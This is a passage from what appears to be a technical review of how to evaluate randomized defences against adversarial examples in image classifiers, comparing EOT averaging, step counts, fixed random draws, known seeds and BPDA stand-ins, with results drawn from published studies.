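| ε/12 | 56% | 86% |
| ε/40 | 85% | 61% |

Averaging looks far better when each step is a quarter of the limit, but far worse when each step is a fortieth of it, because 100 steps of that size are too few to move the coordinate to the edge. When each split uses the better of these step sizes, the two splits perform almost equally well.

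Gao and colleagues report this pattern in an appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, where single-draw PGD worked better with small steps and EOT needed larger ones. They suggest that a less noisy gradient lets the attack safely take a longer step.

Sitawarin and colleagues also found little difference between adding draws and adding steps on Imagenette. With the margin loss on mean logits, each doubling of the budget from 1,000 to 8,000 gradient computations lowered robust accuracy by about 4 points, whether the extra computation went to draws or to steps. Below that range, steps mattered more than draws. Going from 50 steps with ten draws each to 200 steps with five draws each doubled the budget and lowered accuracy by 10 points.

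Extra steps helped more when the gradients were less noisy. With the skip gradient method, which makes draws agree more, going from 10 to 20 draws lowered accuracy by 3 points, while going from 200 to 800 steps lowered it by 12 points, or 6 per doubling. This fits the bound, in which the 1/T term accounts for more of the error when σ is smaller.

Hardware can change the choice between more draws and more steps even when the number of gradient computations is equal. Each step has to wait for the one before it, but a processor can compute the draws within a step in parallel. Ten draws take little longer than one if memory has room for ten copies of every image, but ten times as long if the images already fill the memory. Some defences also make the draws harder to compute in parallel. Sitawarin and colleagues found that using the same order of transformations for all the draws in a step saved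 time, because they could then process the draws as a batch.

Another way to get more from a fixed budget is to reduce the computation in each step. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, noticed that a network's activations change little between the later steps of an attack. Their attack recomputes part of a layer's output only when its input has changed by more than a threshold, and they report stronger attacks than existing methods with the same amount of computation. But they worked with deterministic models. The saving would probably be smaller in a stochastic classifier, where fresh random numbers change the activations even when the image barely changes.

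### Earlier attacks rerun with one draw

Gao and colleagues asked whether attacks on published defences had needed EOT. They first tested a simple defence that rotates each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with changes of up to 8/255, they compared an attack of 10 steps with five draws each to an attack of 50 steps with one draw each. Both attacks succeeded on 100% of images when any wrong label counted, and on 99.0% when the attacker had to produce a chosen label. One draw per step was therefore enough against this defence, but we can't tell from this test which attack is stronger, because both succeeded on all or nearly all of the images.

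They then reran five attacks from Athalye and colleagues and from Tramèr and colleagues with one draw per step. The defences included two not yet described, random cropping and k-winners-take-all. Random cropping, from Guo and colleagues (2018), classifies 30 random patches of an image and takes a vote. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the loss jump as the image changes. It isn't random, but the original attack on it smooths the jumps by averaging gradients over randomly perturbed copies of the image, and each copy counts as a draw.

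| Defence | Original steps × draws | Success | Steps with one draw | Success | Step size, original and rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% | 0.1, then 0.001 |
| Random resizing | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% | 0.1 in both |
| Activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% | 0.1 in both |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% | 0.01, then 0.1/255 |
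| Roth and colleagues' detector | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% | 0.2/255, then 0.1/255 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that EOT is unnecessary against these defences if the attack takes more, smaller steps, because the steps average over the randomness. Only the last two reruns used more, smaller steps. The attack on random cropping kept its 1,000 steps and cut the step size a hundredfold, the attack on activation pruning kept the same number and size of steps, and the attack on random resizing took fewer steps of the same size.

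The random resizing result more likely comes from single-draw gradients that already agreed well enough to fool the classifier than from averaging over steps. If the step size and the limit of 8/255 are on the same scale, a step of 0.1 is longer than a pixel's whole allowed range, so the latest gradient alone determines the image.

The table supports the claim that one draw per step was enough to defeat the defences almost completely, but not that one draw is the best use of a budget. Only the two attacks on the detector used the same number of gradient computations, 4,000 each, and the single-draw attack did 3.9 points worse. Gao and colleagues had not tuned its step size further, so the number of draws may not explain that gap. For random cropping, random resizing and activation pruning, they did not report whether attacks that averaged several draws would have succeeded on the reruns'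 smaller budgets. They present the reruns as a missing test of EOT's contribution and say that the reruns don't invalidate EOT for stronger evaluations.

### Where extra draws helped

Gao and colleagues varied the randomness more systematically, attacking two defences on ImageNet with 10 to 1,000 steps and 1, 5, 10 or 20 draws per step. They tried several step sizes for each combination and reported the best result. The first defence was the noise injection from Barrage of Random Transforms, which adds noise of a randomly chosen type and strength. Targeted attacks on this defence succeeded almost every time with either 10 steps of 10 draws each or 100 steps of one draw each.

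The second defence was randomized smoothing, with a vote over 500 noisy copies of each image. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, single-draw PGD performed well if it ran for long enough. With noise of 0.5, averaging several draws per step gave better results for the same number of gradient computations. A targeted attack with 100 steps of ten draws succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw. With about 1,000 images, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 5.5-point gap is probably not due to chance.

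The size of the gap is less certain, because the smallest step size tested was 0.5/255, a sixteenth of the limit, and smaller steps might have narrowed it. The linear example suggests that an attack with 1,000 noisy steps can do better if each step is much smaller, and Gao and colleagues used steps of 0.1/255 in two of their reruns. A targeted attack also favours averaging more than an untargeted one does. Gao and colleagues suggest that the stricter objective of a targeted attack benefits more from precise gradients.

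How much results vary from draw to draw depends partly on how the network was trained. A network not trained on a defence's noise mislabels many noisy images, so designers usually fine-tune it on such images. Gao and colleagues ran the same targeted attack, with 100 steps of 20 draws each, on CIFAR-10 networks before and after this fine-tuning.

| Noise | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
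|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

Fine-tuning made the classifier more accurate and the attack more successful at every noise level. The low success rates before fine-tuning are poor evidence of robustness, because the classifier's 10.1% accuracy on ten classes was no better than guessing.

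Gao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and invariance (giving the same answer on every draw), and they prove it for a one-dimensional problem with two overlapping classes. Under attack, 59.4% of the undefended classifier's correct answers stay correct. Adding noise that also shifts the inputs raises this to 70.4%. Moving the decision threshold to suit the noisy inputs then lowers it to 65.8%, and taking a vote over many draws returns it to 59.4%.

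They also observed that perturbations looked smoother against networks trained with more noise, which they attribute to smoother gradients. If so, training a defence to classify accurately may also make its gradients easier to follow, which would help explain why one draw is often enough. Training for accuracy doesn't always have this effect, because designers can train for scattered gradients at the same time, as Lee and colleagues did with GradDiv.

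The DRIFT results are weaker evidence for extra draws than they seem. Guesmi and Shafique kept every other setting fixed when they raised the number of draws from 5 to 20, so the stronger attack also used four times as many gradient computations. Keeping 5 draws and taking four times as many steps might have produced some or all of the same 19-point advantage at the two larger limits. The GradDiv comparisons have the same limitation. The results for randomized smoothing at noise 0.5 are therefore better evidence for averaging, even though the gap is much smaller.

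Total computation alone doesn't show whether an attack was thorough. Gao and colleagues criticise the original evaluation of DiffPure for using only 100 steps with 20 to 30 draws each, and argue that simpler defences required far more. But in their own reruns, they defeated random resizing with 200 gradient computations and activation pruning with 500, fewer than the 2,000 to 3,000 used on DiffPure. There is better reason to doubt an attack if its gradient estimates still differ from one another, or if accuracy is still falling when the attack stops.

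### Raising the number of draws during an attack

The number of draws per step can change during an attack. In their paper, Tramèr and colleagues give 20,000 perturbed copies per step for the attack on k-winners-take-all. According to Gao and colleagues, the released code uses 100 copies per step from step 1, 1,000 from step 20 and 20,000 from step 40. A full 100-step run therefore computes about 1.24 million gradients, 98% of them from step 40 onwards. In their table, Gao and colleagues use the middle value of 1,000 for every step, which gives a total of 100,000. Their 40,000-step rerun used about 3% of the computation of the full schedule, not the 40% calculated from the table's total.

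A rising schedule helps because the slopes of pixels that have not reached their limits approach zero near the best image, which makes their signs harder to estimate. A slope ten times smaller needs 100 times as many draws for the same reliability. The 200-fold increase in draws in the k-winners-take-all attack therefore compensates for slopes about 14 times smaller. Early mistakes also matter less, because later steps can correct them.

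Halving the step size has a similar effect to doubling the draws per step. Either change doubles the number of draws, and so the computation, that the attack uses while a pixel moves a given distance. Gao and colleagues' results on k-winners-take-all fit this reasoning. EOT reduced accuracy in fewer steps, but when they plotted accuracy against gradient computations, EOT with larger steps and single-draw PGD with smaller ones followed almost the same curve.

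An attacker can also use more gradient computations on some images than on others. Gao and colleagues advise evaluators to try standard attacks before EOT, and the same order saves computation. If a single-draw attack with 200 gradient computations per image succeeds on 900 of 1,000 images, and the attacker then uses 20,000 on each of the other 100, the total is 2.2 million. Using 20,000 on every image would take 20 million. The attacker must check the first 900 on fresh draws before setting them aside, since a single wrong answer may be due to chance.

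### Comparing estimators fairly

A fair comparison gives each estimator the same number of gradient computations, but evaluators often fix the number of steps instead. For example, *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tests a randomised defence with an attack that runs for 1,000 iterations whether it averages 1, 5 or 10 queries per iteration. The attack uses the classifier's outputs instead of gradients, but the same problem arises. The ten-query version makes ten times as many queries as the one-query version, so an improvement could come from averaging or from the larger budget. Testing several budgets is safer than testing one, because the better split between draws and steps can change with the budget. The defence should also be strong enough that neither attack succeeds on nearly every image.

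Attacks that compute the same number of gradients can still take different amounts of time if their estimators compute different kinds of gradient. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) save memory in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* by recomputing parts of a purification defence on the backward pass, which roughly doubles the time per gradient. In such cases, an evaluator should also report running time.

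Each estimator also needs its own step size. In the linear example, steps of ε/4 for both splits would make ten draws look more than twice as effective as one, while steps of ε/40 would reverse the ranking. The evaluator should choose the step size on images outside the final test, so that an estimator doesn't benefit from a lucky setting. If the best value is the smallest or largest one tried, the search should continue beyond it.

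Finally, the evaluator should save the finished images and score them with the defence's own decision rule, on draws that the attack never used. One scoring pass can be very noisy. Du and colleagues ran three trials on the same 60 CIFAR-10 images, using 20 draws per attack step. Robust accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% when they scored each image with one purification, and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50.

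More scoring draws can also change the gap between attacks, because averaging many outputs favours the more common answer. If the defence gets an image right on 40% of single draws, a vote of 50 draws will usually be wrong, but at 60% it will usually be right. Du and colleagues compared their attack with an earlier one, DiffAttack, on a version of DiffPure. With one purification per image, the defence kept 45.69% accuracy under their attack and 55.49% under DiffAttack. With 50, its accuracy was 42.75% and 61.57%, so the gap grew from about 10 points to 19.

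DiffAttack's original evaluation gave a figure of 46.88%. Du and colleagues warn that counting an image as broken at the attack's first success can make the attack look stronger than it is. However, the two evaluations probably used different images, so their figures are not directly comparable. Scoring again on fresh draws adds little time. On a purification defence with 1,500 random steps, rescoring took Du and colleagues 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation.

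## Reusing the same random draws

An evaluator who runs a copy of the defence controls its random numbers as well as the image. Resetting the seed of the random number generator replays the same draws, so an attack can follow one of three practices:

- **Fresh draws:** the attack samples new random numbers at every step.
- **Fixed draws:** the attack samples one set at the start and uses it at every step. Statisticians call this sample average approximation, because it replaces the average over all possible draws with the average over that set.
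- **Partly fixed draws:** the attack holds some of the random numbers constant, such as the order of a series of image changes, and samples the rest afresh.

Reusing the same draws at every step makes the loss a deterministic function of the image, so if the loss rises from one step to the next, the change to the image caused the rise. Reuse saves almost no computation, because the image changes at each step and the attacker must compute a new gradient for every draw, even an old one.

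### How fixed draws overfit

The weak input in the running example has a slope of 0.1 and noise of 1. If the attacker uses a single fixed draw θ, the slope is 0.1 + θ at every step, and the attack moves the input in the direction of that slope's sign. The loss on that draw rises by |0.1 + θ| per unit of perturbation, which averages 0.80 across possible values of θ. But the sign is right only 54% of the time, so the loss averaged over all draws rises by an average of 0.008. The other 99% of the apparent gain disappears when the defence draws new numbers.

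| Fixed draws | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.265 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.117 | 0.068 |
| 400 | 0.101 | 0.095 |

The best possible perturbation gains 0.1, which lies between the two figures in every row. For any image chosen in advance, the average over the fixed set is an unbiased estimate of the true loss. But the attacker chooses the image where that average is highest, so it is at least as high there as at the image with the highest true loss. The loss on the fixed set therefore overestimates the true maximum on average, while the chosen image's true loss can't exceed that maximum. An evaluator can measure the overfitting by comparing the finished image's loss on the fixed set with its loss on fresh draws.

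Taking more steps doesn't fix the error caused by reusing the same draws. In the earlier example, ten steps with 100 fresh draws each left the weak input on the wrong side of its starting point 0.7% of the time. If all ten steps use the same 100 draws, this happens 16% of the time, the same as after the first step, although both attacks compute 1,000 gradients. Replacing the draws occasionally helps only partly. An attack of 1,000 single-draw steps that keeps each draw for ten steps uses only 100 independent draws, and it ends on the wrong side 21% of the time, compared with 0.6% when every step uses a fresh draw.

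These figures assume a linear loss, where a second gradient from the same draw gives no new information. On a curved loss, the second gradient shows how the slope has changed, but the error due to the choice of draws remains. Overfitting is not a danger when the defence has few enough possible draws for a fixed set to include them all, which may be true of DRIFT.

### Comparing two images

Fixed draws are most useful when an attack compares the loss at two images. Suppose each loss reading has a variance of 1. With independent draws, the difference between two readings has a variance of 2. If the attacker uses the same draws for both images, and the readings have a correlation of ρ, the variance is

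Var(difference) = 1 + 1 − 2ρ = 2(1 − ρ)

Using the same random draws to compare the loss at two images is called common random numbers. If the loss at each image has variance 1 and the two losses have a correlation of 0.95, their difference has variance 0.1, compared with 2 for independent draws. Matching that precision with independent draws would take 20 times as many. The technique works best when the images are close together, because a draw that raises the loss at one then usually raises it at the other. The correlation falls as the images move apart, and if it became negative, sharing draws would make the comparison less precise.

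Auto-PGD's step-size rule depends on such comparisons. In the earlier example, independent readings showed a rise on only 53% of steps. When both readings use the same draw and have a correlation of 0.95, this increases to 62%, and averaging ten shared draws increases it to 84%. Independent readings would need 200 draws per image to reach 84%.

Choosing the best image from a run also means comparing readings. If 100 images are equally good and shared draws give their readings the same correlation, most of the error shifts all the readings equally and doesn't affect their ranking. The best reading is then only about 0.56 typical errors from the average, compared with 2.5 for independent readings.

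The attacker should choose the best image using different draws from those that produced the gradients, because later images will have overfitted to the gradient draws. It is safer to compute gradients from fresh draws and compare losses on a separate fixed set. The fixed set needs only forward passes, which take less computation than gradients.

Finite differences are a third case. They estimate a slope without a backward pass, by measuring the loss a short distance h either side of the image along a direction u:

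slope ≈ ( L(x + hu) − L(x − hu) ) / 2h

If the two readings have independent errors of typical size s, the estimated slope has a typical error of s/(√2·h), which grows without limit as h shrinks. If the readings share a draw and the loss on that draw is smooth, the estimate instead approaches the slope for that draw, whose variance does not depend on h. Backpropagation through a single draw computes this slope directly because it holds the random numbers constant, so it uses common random numbers automatically.

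### Reusing a sample in short training attacks

Published attacks that reuse draws often do so for only a few steps. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) train image classifiers and traffic-light detectors to withstand a patch that an attacker could place in many scenes. During training, they optimize patches to raise the average loss over images and patch positions, but estimate that average from one image and one position. To reduce the variance, they use the same image and position for every step of the attack (usually at most 10 steps) and for the weight update that follows.

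They accept that the patch will overfit the sample, but expect the effect to be weak over so few steps. They say that in their experience the lower variance more than makes up for the bias, though they give no test against fresh samples.

Their training method also limits the harm. The weight update uses the same sample as the attack, so a patch that is especially damaging on that sample is still useful. Each attack starts from a stored patch, and training then moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the attack's result, so it combines information from many samples even though each attack uses only one. When Metzen and colleagues evaluate a finished model, they run 2,500 steps and draw 64 fresh samples at each step.

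Salman and colleagues also reuse noise across steps when they train smoothed classifiers. For each CIFAR-10 image, they sample between one and eight noise vectors and keep them for all of the attack's two to ten steps. They then add the same vectors to the finished adversarial example to make the noisy copies for training. They explain that reuse intuitively "helps to stabilize the attack process".

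Their pseudocode describes training, so it doesn't show whether they reused noise in the 20-step evaluation attack. If they did, overfitting may be one reason that attack, with a single draw, was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network. Overfitting would matter much less with 128 draws.

### Sharing the order of transformations

Sitawarin and colleagues gave all the draws in an attack step the same order of image changes, but their attack still chose at random how strong each change was and whether to skip it. Sharing the order cut robust accuracy on their Imagenette defence from 70.79% to 51.44%. They describe the order as fixed within each attack step, which suggests that the next step uses a new one.

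They attribute the improvement to lower variance, which fell from 0.97 to 0.94 on their scale. They accept that the gradient is biased because it represents only one order. But if each step uses a new order, the bias affects single steps and not the average over many. With mean cross-entropy, the gradient averaged over all orders is the one the attacker wants.

The variance explanation has a problem too. Their measure shows how widely the draws in a step scatter around their own mean, and draws that share an order can agree with each other while all missing the true average. Write V_order for the variance that comes from the order and V_rest for the remainder. The variance of the mean of n draws is then

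- separate orders: (V_order + V_rest)/n
- one shared order: V_order + V_rest/n

If the drop from 0.97 to 0.94 is due to the order, V_order is 0.03 and V_rest is 0.94. With ten draws, the variance is 0.097 with separate orders and 0.124 with a shared one. Sharing the order would therefore make the estimate slightly noisier, so lower variance can't easily explain a 19-point gain.

Cross-entropy weights the draws unequally, which may explain it better. When draws have different orders, some orders probably distort the image more than others, and the draws that leave the classifier less confident dominate the average. If all the draws in a step share an order, their weights should be more equal. Taking the sign at each step also gives every order the same influence on the image, however large its gradients are.

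This explanation is an inference, but an evaluator could easily test it by keeping separate orders and scaling each draw's gradient to the same length before averaging. If unequal weights are the cause, this should recover much of the 19-point gain.

### When the attacker knows the defence's seed

An attacker who fixes the seed in a local copy does not necessarily know which seed the defence will use. The gain measured on the local copy is real if the defence classifies the finished image with the same random numbers. Otherwise, the effort spent overfitting to those numbers is wasted. In the example, an attacker who knows the defence's single draw gains 0.80 per unit of perturbation, eight times the maximum for an attacker who does not know it.

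That advantage shrinks when the defence averages many draws. If it averages 100 fixed draws, an attacker who knows them gains 0.117, compared with at most 0.1 for one who doesn't. A secret seed should therefore matter most for a defence that classifies from one draw, or from a few draws that disagree.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested how much robustness depends on changing the random numbers. They made fixed versions of three randomised defences by resetting the seed before every prediction, then ran the same PGD attacks on the random and fixed versions. For randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10, the two versions were about equally robust when the defence used five or more noisy copies. The example implies a large advantage for the attacker at five copies, so the draws in the real network probably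 agreed much more than those in the example.

The second defence, from *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, refines a noisy copy of the image. It was almost equally robust with random and fixed noise, even when it used only one noisy copy. Either the noise hardly affected the gradient, or the attack failed to exploit the fixed noise.

DiffPure, the third defence, kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed seed. It kept 83% when Lucas and colleagues alternated between two seeds, and with three seeds it did as well as with fresh noise. They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing noise rather than from randomness.

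The 88% figure makes that conclusion doubtful. PGD with EOT has reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 47% on CIFAR-10, although the two tests may have used different perturbation limits. An attacker who knows the three seeds can also compute the exact average over them from three gradients per step. If an attack does no better against three known noise patterns than against unlimited ones, the number of patterns probably isn't limiting it. Lucas and colleagues used Auto-PGD, which compares results between steps, and even two alternating seeds would disrupt those comparisons.

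They also argue that a fixed seed stops an attacker from resubmitting an image until the defence gets it wrong, because the same image always gets the same answer.

Fixing the seed also lets an evaluator check gradients against an exhaustive search. Lucas and colleagues restrict the perturbation to between one and six directions and test every point on a grid. The results would be hard to interpret if the classifier's answers changed from call to call. On an undefended network, a single PGD run found 92% of the images that any of their methods showed to be vulnerable. On k-winners-take-all, it found 63% while the grid search found 95%, so the gradient didn't reveal some of the weaknesses. That defence isn't random, so the result illustrates the check but doesn't show the effect of fixing a seed.

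*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) presents a purifier that uses fixed seeds by design. The purifier searches near the input for an image that a generative model can reconstruct accurately after noise is added. It estimates the reconstruction error from four noise samples at each of 232 noise levels, and it uses the same samples every time. The attacker knows the random number generator and the seeds, so the attacker doesn't need to average over draws.

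Hoang and colleagues compare their results with those of Liu and colleagues, who attacked diffusion purifiers whose random numbers were known in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. The table gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy, in percent, reported in *PurSAMERE*. The attack took 20 steps at a limit of 8/255. The radius is the farthest the purifier may move an image. DDPM and DDIM are two ways of running a diffusion model, and ADDT is a form of adversarial training for that model.

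| Purifier | No attack | Known-seed attack |
|---|---|---|
| PurSAMERE, radius 2 | 91.18 | 48.17 |
| PurSAMERE, radius 2.5 | 88.45 | 63.35 |
| PurSAMERE, radius 3 | 85.68 | 69.08 |
| Diffusion, DDPM | 85.94 | 16.8 |
| Diffusion, DDIM | 88.38 | 4.98 |
| Diffusion, DDPM with ADDT | 85.64 | 17.09 |
| Diffusion, DDIM with ADDT | 88.77 | 39.16 |

*PurSAMERE* also lists 42.2% for DiffPure under an attack of 200 steps with 20 fresh draws per step. The implementations differ, but the much lower figures for diffusion purifiers in the table suggest that part of their robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the random numbers. If a defence draws new numbers for each image, that part is genuine, and the known-seed figures are for a stronger attacker than the defence would face.

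Knowing the seed removes the variance from an attack's gradient, but not the bias. Hoang and colleagues say that a known-seed attack gives a reliable lower bound on accuracy, which would be true if the attack found the worst perturbation. Their attack treats the purifier as the identity function on the backward pass, so its gradient can still be biased. A 200-step attack on 1,000 images left accuracy at 67.9%, close to the 69.08% left by 20 steps on the full test set. More steps therefore made little difference, but a better gradient might lower the accuracy further.

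### When the attacker cannot set the seed

An attacker who can only send images to a remote classifier cannot make two queries use the same random draw. In *Output Randomization*, Park, Khan and colleagues (2021) designed a defence that exploits this by adding fresh Gaussian noise to the class probabilities at each query. They tested it on 100 ImageNet images against three attacks that estimate gradients from outputs. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

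| Variance of the noise | ZOO | QL | BAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 69 | 100 | 92 |
| 0.0576 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Much weaker noise, with a variance of 0.0001, left test accuracy unchanged but reduced QL's success to 73% and BAND's to 58%.

ZOO is especially vulnerable because it measures the slope at each pixel with h = 0.0001. If noise with a variance of 0.0001 gave each loss reading an error of 0.01, the estimated slope would have an error of about 71. To reduce the slope error to 0.1, the attacker would have to average about 500,000 queries at each of the two points.

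A larger h reduces the noise, but the estimated slope is then an average over a longer stretch of a curved loss. When Park and colleagues increased h on MNIST, ZOO became slightly more successful against the defence and much less successful against an undefended network.

They also argue that the estimated slope is wrong even on average, because the attack takes the logarithm of noisy probabilities. As the two queries move closer together, this bias settles at a fixed value while the random error keeps growing. Their formula for the bias contains a factor of 1/h, but the term it multiplies shrinks in proportion to h. An attacker can reduce the bias by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

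Park and colleagues let the attacker average over several queries and doubled the query limit. The ZOO attack still failed with its usual optimiser but succeeded on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with Newton's method, so the first failure was not good evidence that averaging can't work. An attack that used the network's own gradients overcame the noise by averaging a few samples, as one would expect when backpropagation holds each draw's noise constant.

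*Random Logit Scaling* disrupts comparisons in another way, by multiplying all the logits by a random positive factor at each query. This never changes the label, but it changes the scores the attacker compares. Suppose the true class leads by 5 logits, a trial perturbation reduces the lead to 4.9, and the factor is drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5. With a new factor for each query, the lead appears to fall only 52% of the time. Averaging ten queries at each image raises this to about 56%.

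In the paper's own averaging tests, the defence outperformed other randomised defences and significantly increased the effort needed for the attack. Those results apply to attackers who see only the scores. An evaluator with full access can use the same factor for both images, which makes the comparison right every time.

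## Averaging when the backward pass is approximate

Most of the estimators described so far need a usable gradient from each draw, and many defences don't provide one. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) supplies a substitute gradient, but the substitute is usually wrong on average, and taking more draws doesn't correct the error.

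### Running the true defence forwards

Suppose a defence g alters the image x and a classifier f labels the result, so the output is f(g(x)). The exact gradient is the classifier's gradient at g(x) multiplied by the derivative of g. If g leaves the image nearly unchanged, as a denoiser should, Athalye and colleagues replace its derivative with that of the identity function, which is 1. The attacker runs the real defence, computes the classifier's gradient at g(x), and uses that gradient to update x.

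They used BPDA on PixelDefend (Song et al., 2018), which moves an image towards nearby images that are more probable under a generative model. Song and colleagues had dismissed attacks through the whole defence because of vanishing gradients and the computation required. On CIFAR-10, BPDA reduced accuracy from 95% to 9%.

The identity is a poor approximation of a step that changes the form of the image, so the attacker looks for a differentiable function close to the true one and uses it only on the backward pass. Thermometer encoding, from Buckman and colleagues (2018), turns each colour value x into a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced digit k with a ramp, x − k/10 clipped to the range from 0 to 1, which has a slope of 1 wherever the digit is 1. The designers' own attack had reduced accuracy to 50%, and BPDA reduced it to 0%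 at the same perturbation limit.

A stand-in can also be a trained network. Raff and colleagues trained one for each kind of image change in Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT). Each network takes the image and the current random settings as input, so it imitates the change those settings produce instead of an average change.

For a randomised defence, the attacker combines BPDA with EOT at each step:

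1. Draw the random numbers θ₁, …, θₙ.
2. Run the true defence forwards to get n altered images g(x, θᵢ), and classify each one.
3. Compute the chosen loss and its gradient with respect to each altered image.
4. Multiply each gradient by the derivative of the stand-in for the same draw. The identity leaves it unchanged.
5. Average the n results, take a step and project.

Each random draw gives the classifier a different altered image, so the gradients differ between draws even when the backward pass treats the alteration as the identity function. Athalye and colleagues combined averaging with this approximation to attack two random, non-differentiable defences from Guo and colleagues. Image quilting rebuilds the image from patches of clean images, while total variance minimisation drops random pixels and restores them. The attack reduced the accuracy of the stronger defence to 0%.

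### The error floor

Write b for the bias of the substitute gradient and σ² for the variance of a single draw. The average squared error after n draws is

squared error = b² + σ²/n

With a bias of 0.3 and noise of 1 per draw, the bias adds 0.09 to the squared error, and averaging about 11 draws reduces the noise's contribution to the same amount. Going from 11 draws to 1,000 takes about 90 times as much computation but only halves the squared error, from 0.18 to 0.09.

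Averaging more samples can make sign steps worse. For example, if many pixels each have a true slope of 0.1, and the stand-in adds 0.3 to the slope for half of them and subtracts 0.3 for the rest, the estimates average 0.4 for the first half and −0.2, which has the wrong sign, for the second. The table shows the average rise in the loss as a share of the rise from a step with every sign right.

| Draws per step | Squared error with bias | Share of possible rise, no bias | Share of possible rise, with bias |
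|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 8% | 8% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 25% | 16% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 68% | 2% |

With 100 draws, nearly every pixel follows the sign of its biased average, so half move the right way and half the wrong way, and the effects almost cancel. With fewer draws, noise flips the signs of the −0.2 pixels more often than those of the 0.4 pixels, which leaves a net gain that peaks at about 12 draws. An attack that weakens as the evaluator adds draws may therefore have a biased gradient, even though the squared error of the gradient estimate is still falling.

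The example assumes that the bias stays the same throughout the attack. If it changes as the attack alters the image, more steps average some of it out. This fits Athalye and colleagues' remark that BPDA often needs more steps than an exact gradient. Hoang and colleagues give the same reason for their 200-step attack. But extra steps can't remove a bias that persists from one image to the next.

An evaluator can check for bias using forward passes through the true defence. The evaluator chooses a direction from one set of draws and, to avoid overfitting, uses a second set to predict how fast the loss should rise along it. They then move the image a short distance in that direction and measure the actual rise, using common random numbers to reduce noise. If the loss rises much less than predicted, the stand-in is probably biased.

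### Trained stand-ins against BaRT

Sitawarin and colleagues compared approximate gradients with exact ones on their own reimplementation of BaRT. Each draw applied 10 image transformations from a pool of 26, or from a pool of 21 in the version that used only differentiable ones. They attacked it using PGD with EOT on the mean cross-entropy, taking 40 steps of size 4/255 and limiting the perturbation to 16/255. The table gives percent accuracy on 1,000 Imagenette images.

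| Version of BaRT | No attack | Trained stand-ins | Identity | Exact gradients where they exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 88.10 | 52.32 | 36.49 | 25.24 |
| Differentiable changes only | 87.43 | 65.28 | 41.25 | 26.06 |

The attack with trained stand-ins used the identity function for a few of the changes. In the full version, the attack in the last column still used trained stand-ins for the changes that have no exact gradient.

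Replacing exact gradients with trained stand-ins raised the measured accuracy by 27 points on the full version of BaRT and 39 points on the differentiable one. Raff and colleagues used trained stand-ins, so their evaluation probably overstated BaRT's robustness by a wide margin. The 39-point gap is especially clear evidence because the differentiable version didn't need stand-ins.

It is more surprising that the trained networks did worse than the identity, which ignores the image changes altogether on the backward pass. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest four possible reasons:

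- **Reach:** each network has six small convolutional layers, so an output pixel can depend only on input pixels within about 11 positions. Cropping a 224 × 224 image and enlarging the crop moves pixels much further.
- **Training:** the networks may not have learned the best approximation that their design allows.
- **Unfamiliar inputs:** the networks trained on unaltered images, but during an attack they receive images that other changes have already altered.
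- **Chaining:** the gradient passes through several stand-ins in a row, so a single bad one can ruin it.

Errors from chained stand-ins can compound severely even when no single stand-in is very bad. As a rough guide, if ten stand-ins each give a gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the correct one, and their errors are unrelated, the final gradient's cosine similarity to the correct one is about 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35.

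The training objective may be another cause. Raff and colleagues' method trains each network to reproduce the altered image, but the attacker needs the derivative of the alteration. If the true alteration is g(x), a network that computes g(x) + 0.01·sin(100x) is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope can be off by 1. In the reimplementation, every network had a mean squared error below 0.01. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical error could be up to 0.1, which is larger than the attack's limit of 0.063.

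The identity is exact for added noise that doesn't depend on the image, and it doesn't accumulate errors from badly trained networks. It fails when a change moves pixels, because it then assigns the gradient to the wrong ones. This may help explain why both approximations did worse on the differentiable version. That version still includes cropping, which appears in 48% of draws when 10 changes come from a pool of 21, compared with 38% for a pool of 26.

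Sitawarin and colleagues did not test the natural next attack, which would combine exact gradients with the identity for the remaining changes. They also didn't vary the number of draws, so their comparison doesn't show how much of each gap comes from bias. In later tests on ImageNet, Guesmi and Shafique combined BPDA with EOT and measured between 5% and 11% accuracy for BaRT across four classifiers. They used BaRT as a baseline for their own defence and under different settings, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

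A trained stand-in might do better with a different design. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacks a defence that passes images through a learned compression model, using a U-Net as one of its stand-ins. A U-Net processes the image at several scales, so distant pixels can affect each other. The paper also runs PGD with the defence's own gradient and BPDA with the identity. All three are worth running because their ranking depends on the defence.

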